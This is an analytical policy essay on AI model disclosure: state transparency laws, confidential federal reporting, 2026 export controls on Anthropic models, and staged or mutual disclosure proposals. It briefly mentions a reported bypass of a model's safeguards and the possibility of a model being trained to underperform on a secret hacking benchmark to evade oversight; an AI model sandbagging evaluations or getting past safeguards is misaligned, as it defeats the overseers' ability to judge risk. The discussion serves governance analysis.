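Details of how an AI company guards its models resemble the nuclear industry's safeguards information. A criminal who wants to steal a model or get past its filters needs to know the particular defences, just as a saboteur needs to know where a reactor's vital equipment is. Nuclear licensing shows that a regulator can withhold such details and still publish most of the safety case.

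Training methods resemble patents and Restricted Data because a rival could use them to build a similar model. But the transparency laws don't require AI companies to publish their training methods, so the fear behind patent secrecy orders gives little reason to remove information from the documents these companies do have to publish.

None of the four precedents fits an estimate of how far ahead a company is. A better comparison is the size of the American nuclear arsenal, which the government kept secret for decades and didn't fully disclose until 2010. The number wouldn't have helped the Soviet Union build a warhead, but it would have helped Soviet leaders decide how many to build. The chemical data is also relevant, because the Justice Department treated the summary figures as more dangerous than the technical details. But its reason doesn't apply to AI companies, because a terrorist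 would use the figures to choose among thousands of plants, while a rival state already knows which few AI companies matter.

That difference would also make reading rooms much less useful for AI. At ten plants a month, one visitor would need 125 years to read the scenarios for all 15,000 plants. In two months, the same visitor could read documents from the 12 companies that published or updated AI safety frameworks in 2025. A foreign intelligence service could also send someone who has valid identification and can memorize what they read. The rooms work best against people who have few other sources and want to stay anonymous, which describes a small terrorist group better than a government.

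### Federal officials or the company

Federal officials usually know more than an AI company about what a rival has already learned, and they have less reason to publish a figure to impress investors. But they lose little by withholding information, so they may keep it secret for too long, as they seem to have done with patents. They may also hide information that embarrasses them, as the Atomic Energy Commission did. Companies have the same reason to hide their failures, but they gain from publishing their strengths.

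Letting a company decide what to cut from its own report avoids a free-speech problem. A government order to cut the report would face the objections that Nestor raises about patents and that the government met in its case against *The Progressive*. The 1999 chemical law avoided much of this problem by restricting officials and leaving companies free to publish. A similar law for AI could control what officials release, but it couldn't stop a company from announcing how fast its models are improving.

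Older laws require chemical plants, reactor operators and patent applicants to submit the full text of their documents to a federal agency, which can check it and decides what the public can see. SB 53 doesn't require AI companies to show the full text of theirs to any official.

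## Reporting to the national government instead of the public

Developers could report to their own national government in confidence and publish much less. Officials with security clearances could read the full account of a dangerous model, compare it with what American intelligence agencies know about foreign laboratories, and act on it. A rival would have to steal the reports to read them. The United States has tried several versions of this since 2023. The rules of the current one are secret from people outside the government and the companies.

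### The 2023 duty and the testing agreements

In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required companies to report to the federal government on any model they trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that California later adopted. A company had to describe its training plans, how it protected the model's weights, and the results of its adversarial tests. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making the reports quarterly.

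The duty began with training, so it also covered models that a company never intended to sell. It lasted less than 15 months. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the quarterly rule was final. He had campaigned on repealing it, and the Republican Party's platform described it as an order that "hinders AI Innovation". The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, lists competition with China among the reasons for revoking it. The reports were confidential, so the complaint was about slowing American companies down and had little to do with what Chinese readers might learn.

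The other channel was voluntary. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US AI Safety Institute, a new testing office in the Commerce Department, access to major models before and after release. The Trump administration kept the office and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Access to a working model lets officials check a company's claims, which a written report doesn't. But the companies can withdraw, and officials have no right to access a model that a company doesn't offer.

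### The June 2026 order

In April 2026 Anthropic revealed how well Claude Mythos Preview could hack, and the White House began to plan a broader scheme. A draft order in May would have given the government access to such models for up to 90 days. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Trump rejected the draft and on 2 June signed a version that allows 30 days.

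The signed text, published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out how the system should work:

1. Federal agencies build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
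2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". Officials must protect the company's secrets, including from insiders.
4. The developer and the government choose the partners together. The order's stated aim is to let defenders of critical infrastructure use the model early.

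The 30 days are counted back from a model's release to partners, although news reports often describe them as 30 days before public release. The order sets no date for the public release, and a model that never leaves the company has no release to count back from. The benchmark also measures only hacking, so a model would not qualify because it could help make a pathogen or because it greatly sped up its owner's research. The order therefore leaves out much of the risk that the state laws cover, and it gives officials no regular account of internal use.

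Section 3 of the order also disclaims any mandatory licensing of AI models. In June, J. Benton Heath argued in Just Security, an online legal journal, that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing without an existing statute, which the order doesn't invoke, or a new law from Congress. Heath expected courts to block any attempt that lacked one. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department identified an existing statute to use for this purpose.

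### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic requiring a licence before any foreign person could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released days earlier. The requirement applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everybody.

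Officials had apparently learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use its hacking ability. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details. The company had seen a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor flaws, all already known, and said other public models could find them without a bypass. It also said the US government had helped test the safeguards in the weeks before the launch. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior administration official instead blamed the company for its response to the problem. Neither side published enough evidence for an outsider to tell which account was right.

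The letter rested on two legal provisions. One lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets it demand a licence when an item may be diverted to military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, found several novelties in how the department used them:

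- It controlled the model itself. Earlier rules had dealt with a model's weights or source code.
- It treated remote use over the internet as an export. The department had advised the opposite in 2009, 2011 and 2014, and a bill before Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power.
- It applied a provision about military intelligence in particular countries to every foreign person in the world.

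A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. The department lifted the restrictions before the case had resolved much. On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic restored general access to Fable 5 from 1 July.

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter, seen by Reuters, in which Lutnick listed what Anthropic had agreed to in return. The company would look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments. Anthropic's duty to report to the federal government thus came from a negotiation, and no public rule sets out its terms.

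The letter also went out without an interagency review, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, confirmed at a House hearing in July. He said the law didn't require one. Ordinary licence applications go to the State, Defense and Energy departments as well. When a member of Congress asked how the government could make the next laboratory volunteer, Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models", S&P Global (2026) reported.

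On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request, while saying that it didn't want such arrangements to be permanent. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, cites an Axios report that the administration approved a broad launch on 8 July. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had also concluded in June that the administration had created a de facto licensing system. That description seems fair, because a company that declines to take part risks losing its foreign customers overnight.

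By withdrawing the models publicly, the government also showed rivals that it considered them dangerous enough to keep from every foreigner. On the day it lifted the controls, CIA Director John Ratcliffe compared the most advanced models' capabilities to nuclear weapons. That comparison contains no technical information, but it could easily alarm a foreign ministry more than a table of test scores with the failures included. Keeping companies' reports confidential does little to calm a rival if officials make such statements themselves.

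### What the public loses when the rules are secret

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them. The nonprofit Protect Democracy asked for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026) wrote for the group in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the public didn't know which companies were taking part or what law the framework was based on.

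The first release was 132 pages long. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly all of it redacted. On 30 October the government withheld everything else it had found, despite an agreement in September with Protect Democracy, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes the government's index of the 30 documents, which falls into three parts:

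- **The framework.** It is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government cites national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of its own deliberations.
- **A draft executive order from May.** The government identifies this as the record covering the framework's legal authority. It withheld the draft as privileged internal advice and did not cite national security.
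- **Messages to AI laboratories.** There are 28, sent between 25 June and 17 September, naming the partners cleared to use a covered model before release. The government cites national security and commercial confidentiality, because the names come from companies' customer lists.

The security argument for secrecy is stronger for some parts than for others. It is good for the partners' names, which a spy could use to choose whose accounts to steal. The questions in the hacking benchmark also need protection, since a developer could train a model to do badly on them and avoid the NSA's attention. But it is hard to see how China would gain from knowing which law the framework is based on, and the government hasn't claimed that it would. The seven pages of procedure probably fall in between. An edited version could leave out the thresholds and still explain who decides, how long a decision takes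 and how a company can appeal.

Without those rules, the public can't tell what a government-approved release means. The model may have passed a demanding test, or officials may have had it for 30 days and found nothing to object to. Outsiders also can't check whether the government treats similar companies alike. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration naming the Republican National Committee a trusted partner shortly before an election and refusing the Democratic National Committee. Nothing suggests that this has happened, but voters would have no way to find out if it did.

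Secrecy also weakens the checks inside companies. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a LessWrong post, includes a critic's complaint that classifying the details is "egregious", partly because most laboratory staff have no security clearance. An engineer who doesn't know what the company promised can't report that it broke the promise. Deana El-Mallawany, Protect Democracy's lead lawyer in the case, told Marcus that secrecy also makes avoidable mistakes more likely. The June controls may be an example, but outsiders can't tell without the government's evidence. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the approval system "opaque, almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS.

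Foreign allies are uninformed too. In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) asks whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, an American company could have to choose between following the framework and meeting a demand from the EU AI Office, and the EU may not learn of the conflict until it asks.

### The fight over pre-emption

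Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it. Congress could therefore replace the state transparency laws with a requirement to report to the federal government.

Some Republican legislators tried to attach a moratorium on state AI rules to bills that Congress had to pass, and failed. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and two regulators to act against state AI laws (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, 2025). One of the regulators, the Federal Communications Commission, was to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace state ones. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has contested every federal move since then and argues that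 no president or agency can erase a state's AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). The group is right that an executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. An agency can displace one only with power that Congress has given it, so legislation is the firmest way to override state rules.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept pre-emption, and Trahan cited Mythos's hacking abilities as a reason to join him. Obernolte's office says in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the draft is meant to gather comments before the sponsors introduce a bill.

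The draft Great American AI Act would pre-empt state laws on AI development for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that this could include the laws of California, New York and Illinois. In exchange, the draft would require large developers to write and follow risk management plans before they release new models, and to report critical safety incidents to CAISI, which would get $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* adds that the draft also covers transparency, whistleblowers and independent verification organizations. The draft would therefore keep some public disclosure and move the confidential reports to the federal government.

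If Congress passed the draft in early 2027 and its three-year pre-emption clause applied to Illinois's law, the clause would block the first two yearly audits, which are due from 2028. State officials would also stop receiving summaries of the risk from internal use, and no American government, state or federal, would receive them unless the final act contained an equivalent requirement.

| Scheme | What triggers it | What the federal government receives | Can a company refuse? | Are the rules public? |
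|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty, October 2023 to January 2025 | Training above 10^26 operations | Training plans, protection of weights, test results | No | Yes |
| Testing agreements, since August 2024 | A major new model | Access to the model | Yes | In outline |
| Executive Order 14409, since June 2026 | An NSA finding of advanced hacking ability | Access for up to 30 days before partners get the model | On paper, at the risk of export controls | The order is; the framework isn't |
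| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | The developer's status as a large frontier developer | Reports of critical safety incidents | No | They would be |

Supporters of pre-emption often argue that the burden of complying with state laws hurts American companies in their competition with China. Trump's December order described a race with adversaries in which American companies must be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation". OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that China stood to benefit if American companies had to comply with "overly burdensome state laws". That August it asked Newsom to treat a company as compliant with California's rules if it had a safety agreement with a federal agency or had signed the EU's code. SB 53 adopted only part of this idea, letting the state accept equivalent federal incident rules. A year later, OpenAI was asking California for a stronger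 law.

Few opponents of SB 53 claimed that its published documents would inform foreign rivals. The December order did object to state laws that force companies to disclose information, but its reason was that they might violate the First Amendment. Opponents had good reason to make the argument about rivals if they thought it was strong, so the fact that few did is evidence that most didn't think so. The evidence is weak, because the companies that oppose regulation publish much of this information themselves and might not want to draw attention to what it reveals.

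Other writers cite competition with China as an argument against the federal system. *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), an assessment by the risk consultancy RANE, warned that limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models abroad. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* noted that several outlets linked the reversal to the same worry, though officials did not give that reason. By this argument, a confidential system that can block a product can hurt American competitiveness more than a public document does.

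### One federal office or several recipients

The best argument for a single federal recipient is that it could keep the reports safer and understand them better. An agency such as the NSA has classified networks and cleared staff, and it knows more than a state emergency office about what China has already stolen. CAISI can test a model instead of taking the company's word. A single office would see reports from every company and could notice when several had the same problem.

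Federal storage is safer only if it replaces other copies. In the invented figures used earlier, each office has a 5% chance of losing its files in a year and the laboratory has a 20% chance of losing the same information. With three state offices holding copies, the chance of at least one loss in a year is 31%. Replacing the state offices with one equally secure federal office would lower it to 24%, but adding that office to the three would raise it to 35%. The risk on a classified network would be below 5%, though hackers have stolen sensitive federal files before. Pre-emption would remove the state copies but not the one in Brussels, which Congress can't remove.

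The arguments for sending reports to several recipients start from what an administration might do with the information. The James Madison Institute warns that officials who can block a company's revenue can extract concessions, which might concern safety at first and speech later. The Center for American Progress, from the other side of politics, points out that the Defense Department has been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February. The center accepts that the June controls may have been legitimate but sees little reason to give this administration the benefit of the doubt.

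Companies may also write worse reports when the recipient can restrict their models. If a frank account of a weakness could take a product offline worldwide, a laboratory executive has a strong reason to write a vague one. The state laws carry fines of at most $3 million, a much weaker reason to hide something. An office that only collects information, separate from the officials who can restrict a model, would probably learn more. The Great American AI Act draft would instead have the Commerce Secretary, who signed the letters to Anthropic, appoint CAISI's director.

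A president can also end a federal system quickly, as happened with the 2023 reporting duty. State laws don't depend on the president, and California could sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in without federal agreement. But these laws give states little information. After the summer's incidents, Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI called for mandatory incident reports, power to investigate them and a clearer view of internal use. Any level of government could collect those reports, but few states have the staff to investigate a frontier laboratory.

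Some recipients outside the president's control could have access to the federal government's information without holding much of it themselves. The Center for American Progress would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, as long as it had to disclose the restriction, courts could review it, and Congress could perhaps override it. Congress's intelligence committees already read classified material, so a yearly report to them would add only one well-guarded copy.

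The case for one secure office is therefore strongest for technical detail, such as benchmark scores and the workings of a monitor, which few people need and which does the most harm if stolen. It is weak for incidents and a company's overall judgement of risk, because state officials need that information to enforce their laws and a thief would gain little from it. It gives no reason to hide the rules. The 2023 order published its threshold and its list of required information, and kept only the answers confidential.

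## Proposals for staged, delayed and mutual disclosure

Several proposals fall between publishing everything and reporting only to the US government. One would base disclosure on how dangerous a model is, and another on how much each fact would help a competitor. A third would give thousands of outsiders access to internal models, and the most ambitious would have China disclose as much as the United States.

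### Secrecy that rises with danger

In 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a federal standard that would make laboratories disclose their safety tests and plans. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, replied that disclosure could not protect laboratories from Chinese spies. This is Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist who has long criticized excessive government secrecy, not the LawAI researcher who analysed California's incident rules. He would divide models into three tiers:

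- **Low risk.** The government would leave these models unregulated and require only minimal public disclosure, perhaps enough for civil society groups to monitor them.
- **Intermediate risk.** Companies would have to evaluate the models for safety and be open about them, while the state enforced secrecy for the weights and any new algorithms or architectures.
- **High risk.** The state would treat both the models and the methods of building them as secrets. Companies would work in secure data centres that the government audits, and their staff would need security clearances.

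A White House task force of laboratory executives, independent computer scientists and security officials would sort models into tiers. It would consider how far a model can plan and act on its own, how strongly its goals resist attempts to change them, and whether it has both military and civilian uses.

The middle tier would change little about what foreign rivals can learn, because companies already keep their weights and algorithms secret for commercial reasons. The top tier is the plan's main new feature and its weakest point, because the public would learn least about the models it has most reason to worry about. Arnold's evidence also supports only part of that tier. He cites a report by the firm Gladstone AI on attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre, and on Chinese parts that could hide back doors. Guards, audits and clearances would address those dangers,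 and the government could require them without classifying a company's safety findings.

Arnold gives no numerical thresholds, and nearly every frontier model has some military use. The task force would have no member representing legislators or the public, so models might end up in the top tier and stay there, as inventions have under patent secrecy orders.

The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 were a partial test of restricting a model for its hacking ability. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself*, the restrictions caused widespread uncertainty in the cybersecurity market and risked wasting a brief opportunity to strengthen American networks. Classifying such a model would be a bigger problem, since most people who maintain important software have no security clearance.

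### Sorting facts instead of models

Charnock and colleagues propose publishing some facts about every internal model and giving others only to regulators and trusted evaluators. They sort the facts into four categories.

| Category | What a company would disclose | Main risk | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models relate to public ones, their benchmark scores, their share of the company's internal computing, and any jump in ability | Competitors learn about research strategy or a new training run, and may speed up | Delay some facts briefly, normalise computing figures, and give the most sensitive ones only to regulators or evaluators |
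| Usage | The models' tasks, how long they work without human direction, and how many changes to the training process a person reviews | Competitors learn about workflows or new uses, and the public may dislike what it reads | Publish a general summary and give details to trusted outsiders |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, attempts to defeat it, and scores on tests for misaligned behaviour | Attackers learn where the weak points are | Publish general accounts and send sensitive documents through secure channels |
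| Governance | Forbidden uses, who has access, and how staff report concerns | Companies may look less closely at their own practices to avoid having to disclose bad findings | Publish summaries and let outsiders review the rest in confidence |

Charnock and colleagues propose that regulators learn immediately whether a model is a smaller or modified version of another model, and that the public learn a little later. The delay would hide a new training run for a while, but they don't say how long it should last.

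Companies could normalise figures to hide the raw amounts. For example, a company might set its internal use of computing power at 100 in its first report and publish later figures relative to that. This would protect its business plans by hiding how many chips it has and what it spends. But a rise from 100 to 180 would reveal a sudden shift of computing power into AI research as clearly as the raw numbers would, which could alarm a rival. Sharing such figures only in confidence is a better way to avoid this.

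Companies would report whenever their internal use changed significantly, and at least every 90 days. Charnock and colleagues recognise that answering every question would be costly, so they suggest starting with four:

1. Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor for, and what will it do if it sees them?
2. How do internal models' abilities differ, in broad terms, from those of public models?
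3. What safeguards apply to internal models?
4. What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

They acknowledge that more openness about automated AI research could intensify racing, but they consider the risk minimal because regulators and outside experts would oversee companies better. Better oversight is a good reason to accept some risk of racing, but it doesn't show that the risk is small, since a Chinese laboratory's decision to hurry doesn't depend on how well California supervises Anthropic.

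Their judgement is more convincing for some questions than for others. From answers to the first and third, a rival would learn about safety practices and almost nothing about the size of the lead. Answering the second would require the estimate that could alarm a rival, and hacking is one of the examples Charnock and colleagues give. The fourth is less direct. If a company reported that experts reviewed 90% of changes in one quarter and 40% in the next, a rival might conclude that AI was doing much more of the work, although the company might only have become careless.

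The additional risk is still small for companies that already publish this kind of information. Anthropic publicly described Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability 42 days after its staff began using the model widely, well within the 90-day limit. The proposal would matter more for a company that publishes little about its internal models, or for Anthropic if it stopped publishing such information. Calling the risk from the four questions "minimal" therefore seems about right if companies answer the second in general terms, but would be hard to defend if they published shares of computing power every quarter.

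The proposal's weakest point is that it lets each company decide what to publish and what to share in confidence until the risks are clearer. Outsiders would also struggle to check a report without access to the model. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead because a written record could embarrass them later, but that deters them only if someone eventually finds out the truth.

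### Opening internal models to outsiders

Daniel Kokotajlo's proposal, in an essay published by the AI Futures Project, gives outsiders much more to check. He expects that by default only a few dozen people inside a company will judge whether its most advanced AI is safe. He would have chief executives promise not to develop AGI in secret, and he would use company commitments and government rules to make the promise hard to break:

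- Once a company's AI reaches a set score on certain benchmarks, the company would publish its best internal results on every ability of interest.
- It would give at least ten thousand outside researchers closely monitored access to every model it still uses internally, so that they could look for flaws and study how to align it.
- It would publish a safety case, a document explaining why it believes it isn't endangering the public, and keep it up to date. Anyone could comment on it, and employees could criticize it publicly without asking permission.

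He thinks this would apply between ten and a thousand times more brainpower to the safety case. He admits that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but he expects rivals to race and spy anyway, so he thinks people exaggerate this downside.

Wide access is the proposal's weak point. If one researcher in a thousand (an invented figure) would pass their access to a foreign intelligence service, a group of ten thousand would include ten such people. Monitoring would have to tell their questions apart from those of honest researchers who are also trying to make the model misbehave. The June export controls barred every foreign person from two of Anthropic's models, and a similar order would exclude much of the academic world from the programme.

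A company could also delay the duty to publish its scores by not running the benchmark that triggers it. Kokotajlo offers these measures as a first attempt and says he is less sure of them than of the argument behind them.

### What China discloses

Kokotajlo's reporting rule and the proposals by Arnold and by Charnock and colleagues were written with American companies in mind, and those companies already publish more than Chinese ones. American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed 30 companies and found that 60% of the American firms and none of the Chinese firms published detailed information on new risks involving their products, services or customers. The review appeared two weeks before California's law took effect, so it measured voluntary reporting. It came from a campaign for the United States to win the AI race. It also covered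 risks from products, so it isn't evidence about models used only internally. But the gap is too wide for a small change in scoring to explain.

Chinese companies report to the state. According to *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide by AppInChina, which sells services to foreign app developers, a public-facing AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilize people must complete a security assessment. Companies that build, fine-tune or host their own model file it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, while those that use a filed model through another company's interface only register their app. By 30 June 2026 the regulator had reported 988 filings. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced registered generative AI service information* recorded a total of 796 four months earlier. The public sees the model's name and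 its filing or registration number, which a live product must display prominently.

A foreign analyst can learn from this that a Chinese model exists and that the state has let the company offer it, but not what the security assessment found. The filing rules apply to services for the public, so a Chinese laboratory would apparently not need to file a model it uses only internally. An amendment to China's Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 commits the government to stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* calls this a general clause that might lead to further rules.

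Chinese laboratories are more open about the models themselves. CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, counts at least seven Chinese developers that release capable models with open weights. American researchers can download such a model and test it as much as they like, and so learn more about its abilities than they could from any company's report. But they learn nothing about the stronger model the laboratory may be training next, which is the one that matters for judging the size of the gap.

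### Letting each other see the research

In July 2026 Kokotajlo and five co-authors published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which deals with this imbalance by having both countries open their research. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a "verified slowdown" that would delay superintelligence until about 2040. It is a recommendation in the form of a story about the next 14 years. Its verification scheme would work in stages:

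1. The United States and China jointly control the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make.
2. They trace existing chips through sales records and by looking for giant data centres. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, puts the proportion they could find at 98.5%.
3. They move these chips to licensed data centres that inspectors from both countries, and perhaps from neutral ones, can enter.
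4. Some of these centres only serve customers, whose conversations stay as private as they are today. The links between their chips are too slow for efficient training.
5. Companies do their research and training in other centres, where they log and publish everything.

Under one proposal, everyone could see what a company's own researchers can see, including training code and model designs, and could run the same experiments. Weights and customers' data would stay protected. Each country would still regulate its own companies, but could check what the other country's companies were doing. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), in their notes on an interview with Kokotajlo, put the initial cost of the verification hardware at less than $10 billion.

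In Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, a METR evaluator who worked on the cross-company study of internal models explains the appeal of full transparency. METR had to justify each question by its connection to misalignment, so it couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers. For months only a small group inside METR could discuss them, and other experts raised many new considerations once they could read the report. With full transparency, scientists wouldn't need to know in advance which facts would matter. But the evaluator thinks the world will probably have to settle for outside audits, because full transparency would destroy the value of very valuable intellectual property and give away much of the American lead.

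Coe and Vaynman's work on arms control suggests that the plan's openness would also make verification possible. Inspections often fail because inspectors see more than the agreement covers, but they can steal few research secrets if the research is already public.

It also introduces a new danger, because if the agreement collapsed after years of building data centres, each side could race much faster than before. The new centres would therefore have switches that let either country destroy them. In an interview with Lawfare, Kokotajlo suggested a cruder alternative: the United States would build its centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, so that each could easily seize the other's.

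*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique published on a forum, objects that the plan doesn't include a way to settle disputes. In an episode the plan sets in 2031, a Chinese company gets promising results on AI that keeps learning after release. Everyone sees the breakthrough, American regulators want to ban it and Chinese ones don't, and the two presidents bargain and shout until Xi Jinping agrees to a joint ban. The critic doubts that either country would give a rival the power to cripple its economy with so little agreed about what happens before that power is used. A country that depended less on AI might even gain by destroying everyone's data centres. One of the plan's authors replied that transparency would improve on the present situation even without fixed procedures, and invited better ideas. Even if transparency would help, governments will want to know the procedures before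 they sign the agreement, and no one can benefit from it until they do.

The same episode raises a problem with publishing research methods. By Kokotajlo's rough rule, research runs about three times slower with a tenth of the computing power, so a secret project using a hidden 1.5% of a country's chips would run about seven times slower than one using all of them. But the secret project could use every published breakthrough, so full transparency increases what a country gains from cheating in any data centre that inspectors miss, even as it makes cheating easier to detect in the large ones.

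The plan also needs China's agreement, which its proponents expect because China is behind, by about six months in Kokotajlo's estimate. The critic puts the gap at about eight months but doubts that China will feel desperate enough to accept such intrusive inspections, since it leads in batteries, robots and electricity generation. The author who replied conceded that the case would be much weaker if China caught up, though the United States would then have more reason to sign. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that he gave the plan an 18% chance of happening, up from 15% before the Hugging Face break-in.

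He also regretted that the story includes little important domestic regulation before the agreement with China. He now thinks a country is more likely to get such an agreement if it already applies good rules at home. The American state laws could therefore serve in diplomacy as a first step that China could match. A country that discloses first also loses something to bargain with, but the state laws have revealed so little so far that the loss is small.

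### The talks between the two governments

Actual negotiations have been much more modest. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the US and China proposed a system for notifying each other about AI incidents that threaten national security. A summit between Trump and Xi a few days later ended without a formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). Reuters, quoted in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026), reported that the two sides had agreed to set up a communication channel and hold another round of talks in November.

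An incident line would reveal much less than the AI 2040 plan, but it would partly correct the imbalance. Chinese officials could read about the Hugging Face break-in online within days, while a similar accident at a Chinese laboratory might never become public. However, each government would probably decide for itself which incidents threaten national security, and would have good reason to stay silent about an accident in a military project. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reported that each country sees the other as the problem.

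Talks also give each side information about the other. Former American officials argued in July that the talks offer Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). Chinese officials presumably hope to learn the same about the United States.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview's hacking ability in April, and in May the two governments agreed to new talks on AI safety. This is a small piece of evidence about racing, since news of an American lead didn't prevent the agreement. But the announcement may not have caused the agreement, and a government can negotiate and race at once.

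### A jump in hacking ability under each proposal

Suppose an American company finishes training a model on 1 March. Tests that day show it can complete 70% of a set of hacking tasks, compared with 20% for the company's best product. Staff start using it at once, and the company plans to release it on 1 September. The table shows who would learn about the improvement and when.

| Arrangement | American officials | Outside experts | The public | The Chinese government, without spying |
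|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present state laws | State offices by about June, in a summary that may leave out the score | Anyone the company invites | September | September |
| Arnold's top tier | Federal officials, probably in March | Only those with clearances | Possibly never | Possibly never, though a cancelled release would be a clue |
| Charnock and colleagues | By 30 May at the latest, with the score | Trusted evaluators by 30 May, with the score | By 30 May, as a general statement that hacking ability has jumped | With the public |
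| Kokotajlo's reporting rule | March | March, when ten thousand researchers can test the model | March, with the score | March, with the score |
| AI 2040 plan | During training | During training | During training | During training, with the methods |
| US–China incident line | Nothing unless the model causes an incident | Nothing | Nothing | Only if the model causes an incident and Washington reports it |

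The timing of disclosure matters because the lead is short. If the Chinese laboratories are six months behind, they may be close to the same ability by September, so a report at release would give them little reason to change course. A report in March would give them six months to react, and one at the end of May would give them three. A 90-day limit is therefore a reasonable compromise for this kind of fact. A one-year delay would protect almost nothing more, because it would outlast the lead, and it would keep American legislators waiting longer.

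An early warning could have some benefit for the United States even if China receives it. If the Chinese government learned in March that AI could suddenly find many more software flaws, it might spend the following months repairing its own systems, and would then have less reason to fear an American attack. The danger is what its laboratories do in those months, though they couldn't learn how to build the model from the warning alone.

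Besides a warning, American hospitals and power companies also need the list of flaws the model found, or access to the model, which Anthropic gave its partners in April. None of the reporting proposals provides this. From Charnock and colleagues' statement, they would learn only that they should hurry. Kokotajlo's ten thousand researchers would study the model's safety rather than repair other people's software. Arnold's top tier could give defenders access only after clearing them, which would take time.

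If a Chinese laboratory made the same discovery on the same day, Washington would learn nothing from most of these arrangements, because they apply only to American companies. The incident line would help only if the model caused trouble and Beijing chose to report it. Only the AI 2040 plan would let American officials learn about the jump while the Chinese model was still in training.
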